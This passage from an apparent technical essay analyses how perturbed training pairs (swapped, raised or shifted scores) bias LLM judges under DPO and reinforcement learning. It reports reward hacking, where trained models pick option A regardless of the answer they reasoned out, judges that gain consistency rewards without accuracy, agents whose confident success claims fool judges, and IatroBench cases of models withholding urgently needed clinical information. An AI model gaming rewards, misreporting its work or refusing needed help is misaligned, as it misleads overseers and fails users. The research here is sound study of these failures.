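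Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested an extreme version of uneven placement, though on multiple-choice mathematics and not on judges. They trained models on correctly labeled four-option questions whose answer was always option A. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for a prompt and reinforces those that earn more reward than the group's average. On 135 test questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. When the options in the training questions were shuffled too, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right.

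Some of these models still worked out the correct answer and then chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-4.1-mini classified about 66% of test outputs this way, while a stricter check that only looked for the correct number found 19%. A judge could presumably fail the same way, giving a sound rationale and then picking whichever answer came first. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut. Another 200 training steps on shuffled options fixed some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of a small set of general-knowledge questions.

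No one has yet measured how a 60% imbalance compares with a 100% one in this setting. Results from search models suggest that the direction of the bias, at least, follows the training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), passage-retrieval models did best when the relevant text was near the position emphasised in fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with uniform placement flattened the effect.

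Features other than position can also predict the winner. If the longer answer wins 70% of the time in the training pairs, preferring the longer answer lowers the loss to 0.611, a reduction three or four times as large as the one available from the 60% placement. Formatting can work the same way, and some models already favor it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that human annotators preferred the version with markdown formatting 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. Changing the order of the answers doesn't remove these patterns, because length and formatting move with the answer. The developer has to balance them separately, for example by selecting pairs so that the longer answer wins about half the time.

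### Random placement and rewards for consistency

The easiest way to remove position bias is to place the better answer at random, as *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) did for its pairwise preference model. Including both orders of every pair balances the positions exactly. Either way, the formula gives log(0.5/0.5), which is zero, and the training data no longer contains the shortcut.

The judge may still favour one position, though, since language models can do so before any judge training. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half in 21 judges, and found gaps from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The favoured position also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever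 came first in one. Across eight untrained judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), an average of 31.4% of verdicts failed to change correctly when the answers changed places. Verdicts that depend on the order are not much better than guesses. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference on 60–69% of pairs with a stable verdict, but on only 47–51% of those whose verdict flipped.

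DPO on balanced data doesn't by itself remove this kind of bias. The loss measures change from the frozen copy, and on pairs the judge can't tell apart, it is lowest when nothing changes. A judge that started out picking the second answer 90% of the time on such pairs would still do so. The added likelihood term pulls that rate back towards 50%, as does any real ability to tell the answers apart. With β at 0.1, content that favours the first answer by odds of 1.25 to 1 is enough to cancel the old bias at convergence.

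In *JudgeLM*, which used imitation, Zhu and colleagues found that swap augmentation reduced position bias but left much of it in place. For a 7B judge trained on 3,500 examples, it raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same in both orders from 73.5% to 78.9%, and lowered the share that favoured whichever answer came first from 19.8% to 15.3%. Agreement with GPT-4 barely changed, rising from 75.9% to 76.5%. Training on 100,000 examples without augmentation raised consistency further, to 82.6%.

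Reinforcement learning allows a more direct remedy. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, compared three ways of training an 8B judge to name the better answer. One used a single random order for each pair and another used both orders. The third used both orders and gave a reward only if the verdict was right in both. These are their results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs with checkable answers:

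| Training | Accuracy, averaged over orders | Right in both orders | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing both orders barely improved on random placement here. It did better on JudgeBench, raising the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 36.6% to 42.0%, but that benchmark has only 350 pairs. The consistency reward worked on both benchmarks because it favors picking the same answer in both orders, even when the judge is guessing. On a pair the judge can't tell apart, always picking the answer shown first earns half of the ordinary reward on average, the same as any other guess. Under the consistency reward, that strategy earns nothing, two independent coin tosses earn a quarter on average, and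 picking the same answer in both orders earns half. The reward evidently made the judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) used a similar reward for a judge of images and text. Their judge describes the images, checks each answer's claims against its descriptions, and then gives the two answers different scores from 1 to 10. To test consistency, they swap the answers in the input and in the reasoning written so far, then have the judge redo only the final evaluation and scores. The judge earns the reward if it still prefers the same answer. Before they added this reward, the judge picked the first answer about twice as often as the second, even though the labels were balanced. Afterwards, it picked the two nearly equally often.

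Picking both positions equally often doesn't show that a judge is consistent, because a judge whose verdicts flip at random does the same. In *JudgeLM*, when the 7B judge wrote its explanation before its scores, the difference between its first-place and second-place biases fell from 13.1 points to 4.5, but its consistency rose by less than one point. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge might earn the consistency reward with coherent reasoning that ignores the images.

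In a related method, *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts evaluations from both orders into one GRPO group, so each verdict's reward is compared with the rewards for verdicts on the reversed pair. A developer can instead run the judge in both orders, without retraining it, and call any disagreement a tie. That doubles the computation. In *Judging the Judges*, it also lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is unambiguously better, because it discarded correct verdicts.

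None of these remedies teaches the judge how high the scores should be. The reward in *MJ1* depends only on which score is higher, so scores of 10 and 9 for the Moon answers would get the same reward as scores of 4 and 2.

### Good order and good scores

A judge that puts answers in the right order may still not give them sensible scores. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested how well untrained judges' scores agree with their comparisons. They had each model score answers one at a time on a five-point scale, then compare the same answers in pairs, and counted a conflict whenever the scores implied a different result from the comparison. Over 10,800 pairs, the conflict rate was 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o, 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 36.7% for Llama-3.2-3B.

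Not all of these conflicts are real reversals. Two answers with equal scores count as a conflict if the comparison has a winner, and so do two answers with different scores if the comparison is a tie. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and recorded disagreements as ties, so position bias also affects the total. A finer scale removes some of the conflicts. When the judges scored out of 100 and the researchers averaged over the judge's score probabilities, the rate fell to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o. Those rates are still high enough to show that a model's comparisons are a poor guide to its scores. However, these judges weren't trained on swapped scores, so the figures don't measure the effect of a swap.

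Training can also change a judge's comparisons and scores separately. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model retrained for reasoning, had a conflict rate of 58.8%, twice that of Llama-3.1-8B. The DPO experiment by Wang, Xu and colleagues described earlier also suggests this, since training on wrong evaluations improved their judge's comparisons far more than its scores.

Several recent methods train a judge to score single answers using only preferences between two answers, which is the same information that a swap contains. In *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes four evaluations of the preferred answer and four of the other, seeing one answer at a time. An evaluation of the preferred answer earns a reward if its score is above the other answer's average, and an evaluation of the other answer earns one if its score is below the preferred answer's average. This raised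 an 8B judge's accuracy on JudgeBench from 62% to 70%. But all four of the paper's benchmarks test whether the judge can tell which answer is better, so a judge that gave every answer an extra point would do just as well, as long as no score went past the top of the scale.

They also tried rewarding the size of the gap between the two groups' scores, and training collapsed as the scores drifted towards the extremes. The bell-curve calculation predicts the same drift for swapped scores. The version that worked stopped rewarding a score once it was on the correct side of the other group's average.

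Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8B judge to score one answer at a time, rewarding it when the preferred answer got the higher score. The order of the answers can't affect these scores, but the judge can give both answers the same score. On PPE Correctness, it ordered 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied 9.4%. Counting each tie as half right gives an accuracy of 58.5%, almost the same as that of the judges that compared answers directly.

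When such methods need an absolute score level, they have to get it from another source. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) sets its training targets symmetrically around zero when the data contain only preferences. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) first trains its judge to imitate GPT-5-mini's decisions on whether each answer meets each criterion, then applies reinforcement learning that rewards only the order of the answers.

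The level of the scores matters if, for example, a developer publishes only answers that score at least 4, but not if the scores are rewards in GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels out a point added to every answer's score.

Even then, training on scores may have an advantage. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, trained one reward model on people's five-point ratings of images and another on their preferences between two images, then used each to train an image generator with GRPO. Judging from visual examples, they considered the first generator's images consistently better, and they attributed this to the richer information in absolute scores. A better overall level of scores can't explain the result, since GRPO would have removed it. More accurate gaps between scores might explain it. The instructions might also explain it, since annotators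 rated single images on quality and fidelity but compared pairs by a strict list of priorities that began with how well each image matched its prompt.

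## Adding points and subtracting points

A judge is severe if it gives lower scores than the reference, and lenient if it gives higher ones. Adding points to create the rejected evaluations pushes a judge towards severity, and subtracting points pushes it towards leniency, because training makes the rejected scores less probable relative to the preferred ones.

If every rejected score is a point too high, a judge can get every pair right by always choosing the lower number, without reading the content being scored. Likewise, always choosing the higher number works if every rejected score is a point too low.

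A judge needs to learn very little of this rule to become noticeably harsher. Suppose training tilts the judge towards low scores by reducing each score's logit by 1 relative to the logit of the score below it, whatever the answer. The judge in the earlier worked example gave an average score of 3.58 to an answer with a reference score of 3. The tilt lowers that average to 2.65. But with β at 0.1, the loss has only fallen from 0.693 to 0.644, and the push towards lower scores is still 95% of its initial strength. The opposite tilt, which comes from subtracting points, raises the average to 4.15.

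Adding points in half the pairs and subtracting them in the other half removes most of the problem. A tilt towards low scores then raises the margin on one half by as much as it lowers the margin on the other, so the average loss is lowest with no tilt. If an answer with a reference score of 3 appears in both kinds of pair, training has to raise the 3 relative to both the 2 and the 4, which no tilt can do.

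### A mix of 70% and 30%

Suppose a developer adds a point in 70% of the pairs and subtracts one in the other 30%, and all the scores are far enough from the ends of the scale for both to be possible. Take two neighbouring scores, 3 and 4, that are equally common as reference scores. A 3 becomes a 4 with probability 0.7, and a 4 becomes a 3 with probability 0.3. The formula for content-blind rules gives

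βu = log(0.7/0.3) = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85

where u is the change in the logit of the 3 relative to the 4. With β at 0.1, u is about 8.5, which multiplies the odds of a 3 over a 4 by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. The same shift applies at every step of the scale, so a single tilt towards low scores produces all of them. It lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.611.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove the same result for ordinary preference data, where the share of raters who prefer one text replaces the 70%.

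The 70/30 split determines the push by itself only if neighbouring scores are equally common. If 4 is twice as common as 3, the ratio becomes 0.7/(0.3 × 2), and u is 1.5. If 3 is twice as common as 4, u is 15.4. When one score is more common, even a 50/50 split pushes the judge towards it, as does any symmetric rule. There is no push between 3 and 4 if the data contain as many pairs with a 3 chosen over a 4 as pairs with a 4 chosen over a 3. A developer can count both kinds of pair for any two neighbouring scores and drop the surplus.

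Real training should stop well short of a shift of 8.5. The push weakens as the shift grows, and is about half as strong by the halfway point. Training runs are also short and use small steps. Wang and colleagues' *TrustJudge* reports DPO settings of β = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.0000005 and a single pass over the data. The likelihood term, which Yu and colleagues included to prevent over-optimization, also limits the shift. A judge that reads the answers solves many of the pairs properly, and those pairs then contribute little to the push.

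Chen and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B on human preferences about conversations and tracked the pairs for which the model initially gave the worse answer the higher probability. When the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of these pairs. The answers were long, though, and single scores are much easier to reorder. Chen and colleagues also show that a pair is in the right order only once its loss falls below −log σ(βc), where c is the frozen copy's log-odds in favour of the wrong text. If c is 50, which is possible for two long texts, the loss has to fall below 0.007. In the worked example, a loss of 0.668 was enough.

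A judge trained on this mix could still become too harsh, even though it won't become 4,800 times more inclined to give the lower score. A shift of 1, less than an eighth of the optimal shift, lowers the average score in the example by almost a full point.

### Raising both answers together

When a judge scores two answers at once and the developer adds a point to both scores, the answers stay in the correct order, so the pair trains the judge only on how high the scores should be.

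The bell-curve model from the discussion of swaps makes this precise. With centres μ_A and μ_B, a common width τ and reference scores a and b, the log-odds of the right scores over the raised ones are

log [π(a, b) / π(a + 1, b + 1)] = (a + b + 1 − μ_A − μ_B) / τ²

The loss from swapping the scores depends only on the difference between the two centres, while the loss from raising both scores depends only on their sum. When both scores are raised for the Moon answers, a judge centred on 4 and 2 therefore has the same loss as one centred on 3 and 3, which scores both answers the same, or one centred on 2 and 4, which scores the wrong one higher. A judge centred on 3 and 1 has a lower loss than any of these, because the loss keeps falling as the sum drops.

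A judge that has to get both the order and the level of the scores right therefore needs both swaps and shifts. Swaps tend to widen the gap between the scores too far. Raised scores tend to lower the level too far, unless the developer adds an equal number of lowered pairs. The developer could also raise only B's score, which gives 4 and 3. In the model, that pair depends only on μ_B, so it is the same as a pair for a judge that scores one answer at a time.

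### Which way real judges err

If most judges are lenient, adding points would imitate their mistakes, and training would counteract those mistakes. The evidence that judges are generally lenient is fairly strong for some tasks and absent for others.

Peer review is one of the tasks where most models are lenient. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models rate 898 accepted and rejected papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences. Most models rated the papers above the average human rating. On scales from 1 to 10, Llama-3.3-70B was above it by 1.50 points for ICLR 2023, 1.81 for ICLR 2025 and 2.43 for NeurIPS 2022. GPT-5.4 was below it on the two ICLR samples, by 0.45 and 0.54 points, and GPT-5.4-mini was below it on all three samples. The gap also varied with the paper's subject, and was often larger for machine-learning systems than for reinforcement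 learning.

Judges of computer-using agents are lenient too. These agents click and type to complete a task, and the judge decides from the record whether they succeeded. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs that people had labeled. The judges accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones, or about twice as often for the strongest judges. A few judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were strict. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts on 302 answers. Four were lenient, and GPT-5.4 was slightly severe, by 1.12 percentage points.

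Student essays give nearly the opposite result. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven gave lower scores than humans did, by 23 to 189 points. On 1,400 English essays, all 11 models still available were too harsh on all four essay topics. Two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale on those topics, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%.

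Llama-3.3-70B, which appears in both studies, gave average scores that were too high by 17% to 27% of the scale for conference papers, too high by 3% for Portuguese essays and too low by 19% for English essays. The prompts and human standards also differed, so the task may not be the only cause, but the model's leniency clearly isn't fixed. Leniency can also change between versions in a product line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. Training pairs that were right for one version could easily be wrong for the next.

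Some judges give one score more often than the others. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the scores that five models gave on a five-point scale with human scores for the same answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, while GPT-4o and Mistral-Small leaned towards 4. When the prompt included a reference answer labelled with a score from 1 to 4, several models gave scores close to that one, and DeepSeek-V3 was among the most affected. These distributions don't show which individual answers a model overrated. But a judge that gives too many 4s will tend to overrate weak answers and underrate excellent ones, and adding points to every score or subtracting points from every score wouldn't reproduce that.

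### Harm that a judge scored as zero

The most lopsided result comes from *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), which used 60 clinical scenarios to test whether models withhold information that a person urgently needs. In one, a patient with ten days of alprazolam left and no available psychiatrist asks how to taper the drug safely. Each answer received an omission harm score from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the model refused to engage with the situation at all.

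Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers as the ordinary judge, using a rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 scored them in a structured evaluation, in which it checked each answer against a physician's list of critical actions, marked each action as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, and then gave a score with a short explanation. Over 767 answers that both models scored, the average omission harm was 0.15 from the judge and 1.06 from the structured evaluation. The judge gave a 0 to 477 (86.6%) of the 551 answers that the structured evaluation scored at 1 or more. The judge's score was the higher of the two for only one answer.

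On a scale of harm, a low score is lenient, so a developer who wanted to copy this judge's apparent leniency would have to subtract points from the reference scores. A script that always adds points to simulate leniency would instead simulate harshness on such a scale and train the judge to find even less harm.

The judge may not have been at fault, though. Two physicians scored 100 answers with the judge's own rubric, and they agreed with the judge at least about as well as with each other. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.571 between the judge and one physician, 0.745 between the judge and the other, and 0.578 between the two physicians. Gringras concludes that the rubric is responsible, because it caps the harm score at 1 for any refusal that refers the user to help they can act on. A better judge with the same rubric would make the same omissions. The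 physicians' scores also provide less support for the structured evaluation than for the judge, because their sample included only seven of the answers that the structured evaluation had scored.

This matters for training because how far a score is too high or too low depends on the reference score. If the reference scores come from one procedure and the judge's prompt describes another, a consistent gap between the judge's scores and the reference scores may reflect different standards rather than errors by the judge. DPO could close that gap by training the judge to depart from its rubric, but rewriting the rubric would be simpler, and people could still see what the scores mean.

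### Copying the observed direction

A developer who has measured a judge's errors on the right task and found mostly leniency can reasonably add points more often than subtract them. The rejected scores then resemble the ones the judge would give, so training focuses on comparisons that the judge gets wrong. The judge learns little from errors to which it already assigns a very low probability. Adding points also has the side effect of pushing scores down in general, which helps if the judge is too generous.

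But the size of that push doesn't depend on the size of the judge's error. In the worked example, a tilt of about 0.67 would bring the judge's average score down from 3.58 to the reference score of 3, but the 70/30 mix pushes toward a tilt of 8.5. It would do the same if the judge had started out perfectly calibrated or too harsh, because DPO measures every change from the frozen copy. The developer has to stop training at the right moment or rely on the likelihood term to limit the change.

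A more basic objection is that lowering the judge's average score doesn't teach it which answers deserve lower scores. Suppose a judge gives both Moon answers a 4. Its errors are 0 for A and +2 for B, so its scores are one point too high on average. If training lowers all its scores by a point, both answers get a 3. The errors are now −1 and +1, which average to zero. But the average size of an error is still one point, and the judge still gives B the same score as A despite B's mistake about the Earth's shadow.

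This could happen with agent judges. Sun and colleagues found that judges relied heavily on the agent's written account of what it was doing. Removing that text lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, whereas changing which screenshots the judge saw made almost no difference. A judge is therefore likely to pass a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success. To catch such a run for the right reason, the judge has to compare the claim with the screen, but it can also catch more failures just by rejecting more runs.

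They then trained their own judges to be less lenient, first by imitating verdicts on which several strong judges agreed, then by reinforcement learning on failed runs that looked like successes. On their own benchmark, the 9B judge caught 86.0% of failures, up from 59.9%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, rose from 79.4% to 86.3%, so the judge had become better at telling failures from successes. On three benchmarks built by other groups, it caught more failures and recognised slightly fewer successes, but balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat, so there the judge had mostly become stricter. These judges were trained on real failures and reasons for each verdict, which are far richer data than altered scores, so training on added points alone seems unlikely to do better.

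A developer who only wants to remove an offset doesn't need to train the judge. Sunkavalli measured each judge's average error on 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it from the judge's other scores. Averaged over the judges, this reduced the typical error (the root mean square) from 191 points to 160, and using only ten essays reduced it to 167. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1% before the correction. Afterward, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the mark, down from more than half.

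Training on added points is worth the expense of a DPO run only if it beats subtracting a constant from the untrained judge's scores, which is a fairly demanding standard for score perturbation.

### Signed error for each reference score

Adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change the correlation, so correlation can't measure a judge's severity. In Sunkavalli's study, the correlations between the 12 judges and the human scores for the Portuguese essays were between 0.47 and 0.56, although the judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the offset alongside agreement for this reason.

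The natural check is the mean signed error, but averaging over all answers can hide errors in opposite directions. In the Arabic study, Grok 4.3 scored some answers well above the experts' scores and others well below, and the errors nearly cancelled. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided the extremes of the scale, which raises the scores of weak answers and lowers those of strong ones. This can also leave the mean error near zero.

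Reporting the mean signed error separately for each reference score exposes this. Here is an invented example with the same number of answers at each score:

| Reference score | Before training | After all scores drop by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| All | +0.6 | 0.0 |

The rows show that after training the judge is still too generous to the worst answers and has become too harsh on the best ones, which it used to score correctly. These errors offset each other in the overall average, which makes the judge look fixed. If training had taught the judge to recognise weak answers, the first three rows would have moved towards zero and the last two would have stayed the same.

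The pattern in the middle column is realistic. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-mini rated 1,441 conference papers. Its ratings were closer to the human reviewers' for stronger papers than for weaker ones, which it overrated even though the prompt asked for critical reviews and included an example paper for each possible rating.

Errors in the reference scores can produce part of this pattern. Even an excellent judge will look generous on the answers with the lowest human scores, because the human rater marked some of them too low by chance, and harsh on those with the highest scores, because the rater marked some of them too high. On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli's judges were on average 62 points too generous to the weakest fifth and 216 points too harsh on the strongest fifth. To find out how much of this was real, he grouped the English essays,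 which had two independent human raters, by one rater's score and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay topics, but not on the third, and on the fourth the pattern reversed.

A developer with two ratings per answer can do the same. The check also needs enough answers at each score. If individual errors have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the mean is 0.2 with 25 answers and 0.1 with 100. With 25 answers, the developer couldn't distinguish the table's error of −0.1 at a reference score of 3 from zero, but could easily detect the error of +0.9 at a score of 1.

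## How far to move the score

*Atla Selene Mini* gives the clearest published rule for how far to move a score. When the judge had to pick the better of two answers, or answer yes or no, Atla reversed the verdict. On a 1-to-5 scale, Atla moved the score by two points according to the report's wording, or by at least two according to its example.

In the comparison data that allowed ties, Atla always used A or B as the rejected verdict, so a tie was never rejected even though it could be correct. A judge can therefore get every pair of verdicts that includes a tie right by preferring the tie, without reading either answer. A rule that only adds points is one-sided in the same way. The likelihood term limits this problem because it also raises the probability of A and B wherever they are correct.

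### Selene Mini's data and results

Atla built its pairs from 16 public data sets, with 577,000 data points in all. In 70% of the pairs, the evaluations include critiques (Atla's word for rationales) as well as judgments. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on them took 16 hours on eight GPUs. These are the averages on 11 benchmarks that were not in the training data:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Selene Mini |
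|---|---|---|
| Scoring one answer (correlation, 3 benchmarks) | 0.468 | 0.648 |
| Comparing two answers (accuracy, 6 benchmarks) | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| Classifying an answer (accuracy, 2 benchmarks) | 0.825 | 0.847 |
| Average of the three tasks | 0.660 | 0.756 |

Scoring improved the most. LFQA, which compares long answers to questions, was the only benchmark that got worse. Its accuracy fell from 0.730 to 0.688. Agreement with experts rose from 0.64 to 0.74 on medical conversations and from 0.664 to 0.717 on financial questions.

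These gains come from the whole recipe, and nobody can say how much the score rule contributed. Atla's ablations covered which data sets to include and whether to filter four of the largest with a reward model. Atla didn't report a version with one-point or three-point moves, or one that only imitated the chosen evaluations. The scoring results are also correlations, which would stay the same if the judge squeezed all its scores evenly towards the middle of the scale, as the rule could well make it do.

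### The ends of the scale

Because a 1 can only move up and a 5 can only move down, some scores are used as the rejected score more often than others, even if all five reference scores are equally common. Under the "at least two points" rule, 1 is the rejected score for half of the 3s, half of the 4s and a third of the 5s. Each reference score makes up 20% of the data, so 1 is the rejected score in 26.7% of the pairs (20% × (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)). The table gives the same calculation for every score and for two other rules.

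| Rejected score | One point either way | Exactly two points | At least two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 26.7% |
| Pairs won by preferring the more extreme score | 60% | 60% | 43% |

Here a score is more extreme the further it is from 3, and a judge picks at random between two equally extreme scores. Under Atla's apparent rule, a judge that prefers the less extreme score picks the correct one in about 57% of pairs. (The 60% given earlier for this rule excludes ties.) With moves of one point either way, a judge that prefers the more extreme score is correct in 60% of pairs, because a 1 always becomes a 2 but a 2 becomes a 1 only half the time. A judge that takes the shortcut would learn to avoid the ends of the scale under Atla's apparent rule and to favour them under one-point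 moves.

The one-point rule creates a stronger shortcut than Atla's "at least two points" rule. Its imbalance is confined to pairs that set a 1 against a 2 or a 5 against a 4, where the end score is the preferred one two times out of three. Exploiting this lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.659, compared with 0.680 under Atla's rule. With β at 0.1 and training run to convergence, the one-point rule multiplies the odds of an end score over its neighbour by about a thousand, while Atla's rule multiplies the odds of a middle score over an end score by 58.

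Atla's slightly loose wording suggests that it moved every score by exactly two points. If it had, the shortcut would have pointed towards the ends of the scale again, so which way the judge leans depends on the exact size of the move.

A developer can remove either imbalance by throwing away 20% of the pairs. Under the one-point rule, the developer drops half of the pairs with a reference score of 1 or 5, and under "at least two points", a third of the pairs with a reference score of 2, 3 or 4. Whenever two scores are paired, each is then the reference score half the time. Real reference scores are rarely spread evenly, so it is safer to count the pairs than to trust these fractions.

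### Clipping, and other scales

A script might instead clip scores that leave the scale, turning a 0 into a 1 and a 6 into a 5. With one-point moves in either direction, 20% of the pairs then have the same score on both sides. If the two evaluations also share a rationale, they are identical, so the DPO margin is always zero and the pair adds nothing to the gradient, which is wasteful but harmless. The developer would have to discard these same pairs to balance the rule. But if a model has written a separate argument for the supposedly wrong score, DPO trains the judge against an evaluation whose score is correct.

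Clipping a two-point move is worse. A 2 that should have become a 0 becomes a 1, and a 4 that should have become a 6 becomes a 5. The reverse never happens, because a 1 moves to 3 or stays at 1, and a 5 moves to 3 or stays at 5. The correct score is therefore always the 2 in a pair of 1 and 2, and the 4 in a pair of 4 and 5. These pairs make up a quarter of those with two different scores, and the judge can drive the loss on them towards zero without reading any answers.

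The distance also has to suit the scale. *Atla Selene Mini* mentions rating hallucinations as 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (severe). No score on that scale is two points from 1, so under Atla's rule the middle score would never appear in a training pair. On a scale from 0 to 100, few people could defend a difference of only two points.

### When the wrong score is right

Reference scores contain errors, and a small move can land on the true score by accident. Suppose the reference score is exactly right for 60% of answers, one point too low for 20% and one point too high for 20%. Away from the ends of the scale, adding points then has these results:

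| Points added | Rejected score is the true score | Both scores are equally far off | Reference score is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Subtracting points gives the same percentages as adding them. Adding one point makes the rejected score correct whenever the reference score was one point too low, and subtracting one point makes it correct whenever the reference score was one point too high. A two-point move never makes the rejected score correct, but in 20% of the pairs the true score is halfway between the reference and rejected scores, so neither is better.

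How much this matters depends on whether the errors are random. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) analyze DPO when a share ε of preference labels is reversed. The log-odds of the chosen text over the rejected one would grow without limit if every label were correct, but with reversed labels they settle at log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, the same formula as for the 70/30 mix. If ε is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the log-odds settle at 13.9, or odds of about a million to one.

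So the judge still prefers the recorded score. That is sensible when the errors are random, but a million to one is far too confident when the recorded score is only three times as likely to be true as the one above it. Predictable errors do more harm. If the raters consistently scored short answers one point too low, adding a point to a short answer's score would always produce the true score, and the judge would learn to avoid it. Errors are probably also more common in close cases. The simulations in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) make this assumption, with labels more likely to flip when the two things compared are similar in strength.

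Reversing a wrong verdict always produces the right one, because there are only two verdicts. If 10% of the recorded verdicts are wrong, 10% of the rejected verdicts are right. Moving a wrong score doesn't always correct it. In the example, 40% of the reference scores are wrong, but a one-point move produces the true score only 20% of the time.

Verdicts may be wrong less often to begin with, though. If two answers have true scores one point apart, and each reference score errs independently at the rates above, the reference scores put the answers in the wrong order only 4% of the time and tie them 24% of the time. If the true scores are two points apart, the order is never wrong. The doubtful verdicts are those between equally good answers, whose reference scores differ 56% of the time. When they differ, neither the recorded verdict nor its reverse is correct.

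### What large moves leave out

Large moves avoid the true score by never comparing adjacent scores. Under Atla's rule, no pair compares a 3 with a 4, although most of a decent judge's mistakes are probably off by one point.

The bell-curve model from the earlier sections shows how much room this leaves. If the judge's scores are centred on μ with width τ, the log-odds of the reference score r over a rejected score r + d are

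log [π(r) / π(r + d)] = d(r + d/2 − μ) / τ²

The sign changes at the midpoint between the two scores. If the reference score is 3 and the rejected scores are 2 and 4, both pairs are in the right order only when μ is between 2.5 and 3.5. With rejected scores of 1 and 5, μ can be anywhere between 2 and 4.

The rejected scores constrain a reference score of 2 even less. Under Atla's rule they are 4 and 5, so any centre below 3 gets both pairs right, and the loss keeps falling as the centre moves down past 2 towards 1. In the same way, the centre for a reference score of 4 moves towards 5. This outward pull opposes the inward pull of the content-blind shortcut, and the arithmetic doesn't settle which would be stronger in a real judge. The likelihood term counters both by raising the probability of the reference score itself.

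Mixing small and large moves seems a reasonable compromise. A developer with two ratings per answer could move the score by one point where the raters agree, since those reference scores are more reliable, and by more where they disagree.

The closest experiments vary the score gap between two answers rather than between two evaluations of one answer. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compares three training sets of 5,000 pairs each, with score gaps of 1, 2, and 3 or more. The trained models satisfied 80.9%, 82.9% and 83.2% of the constraints in SysBench, a test of following instructions over several turns. Nearly all of that gain came from raising the gap from 1 to 2, but on a second benchmark, Multi-IF, more of the gain came from the largest gaps. The paper's explanation is the same as the argument above, that an occasional scoring error is less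 likely to reverse a pair with a large gap.

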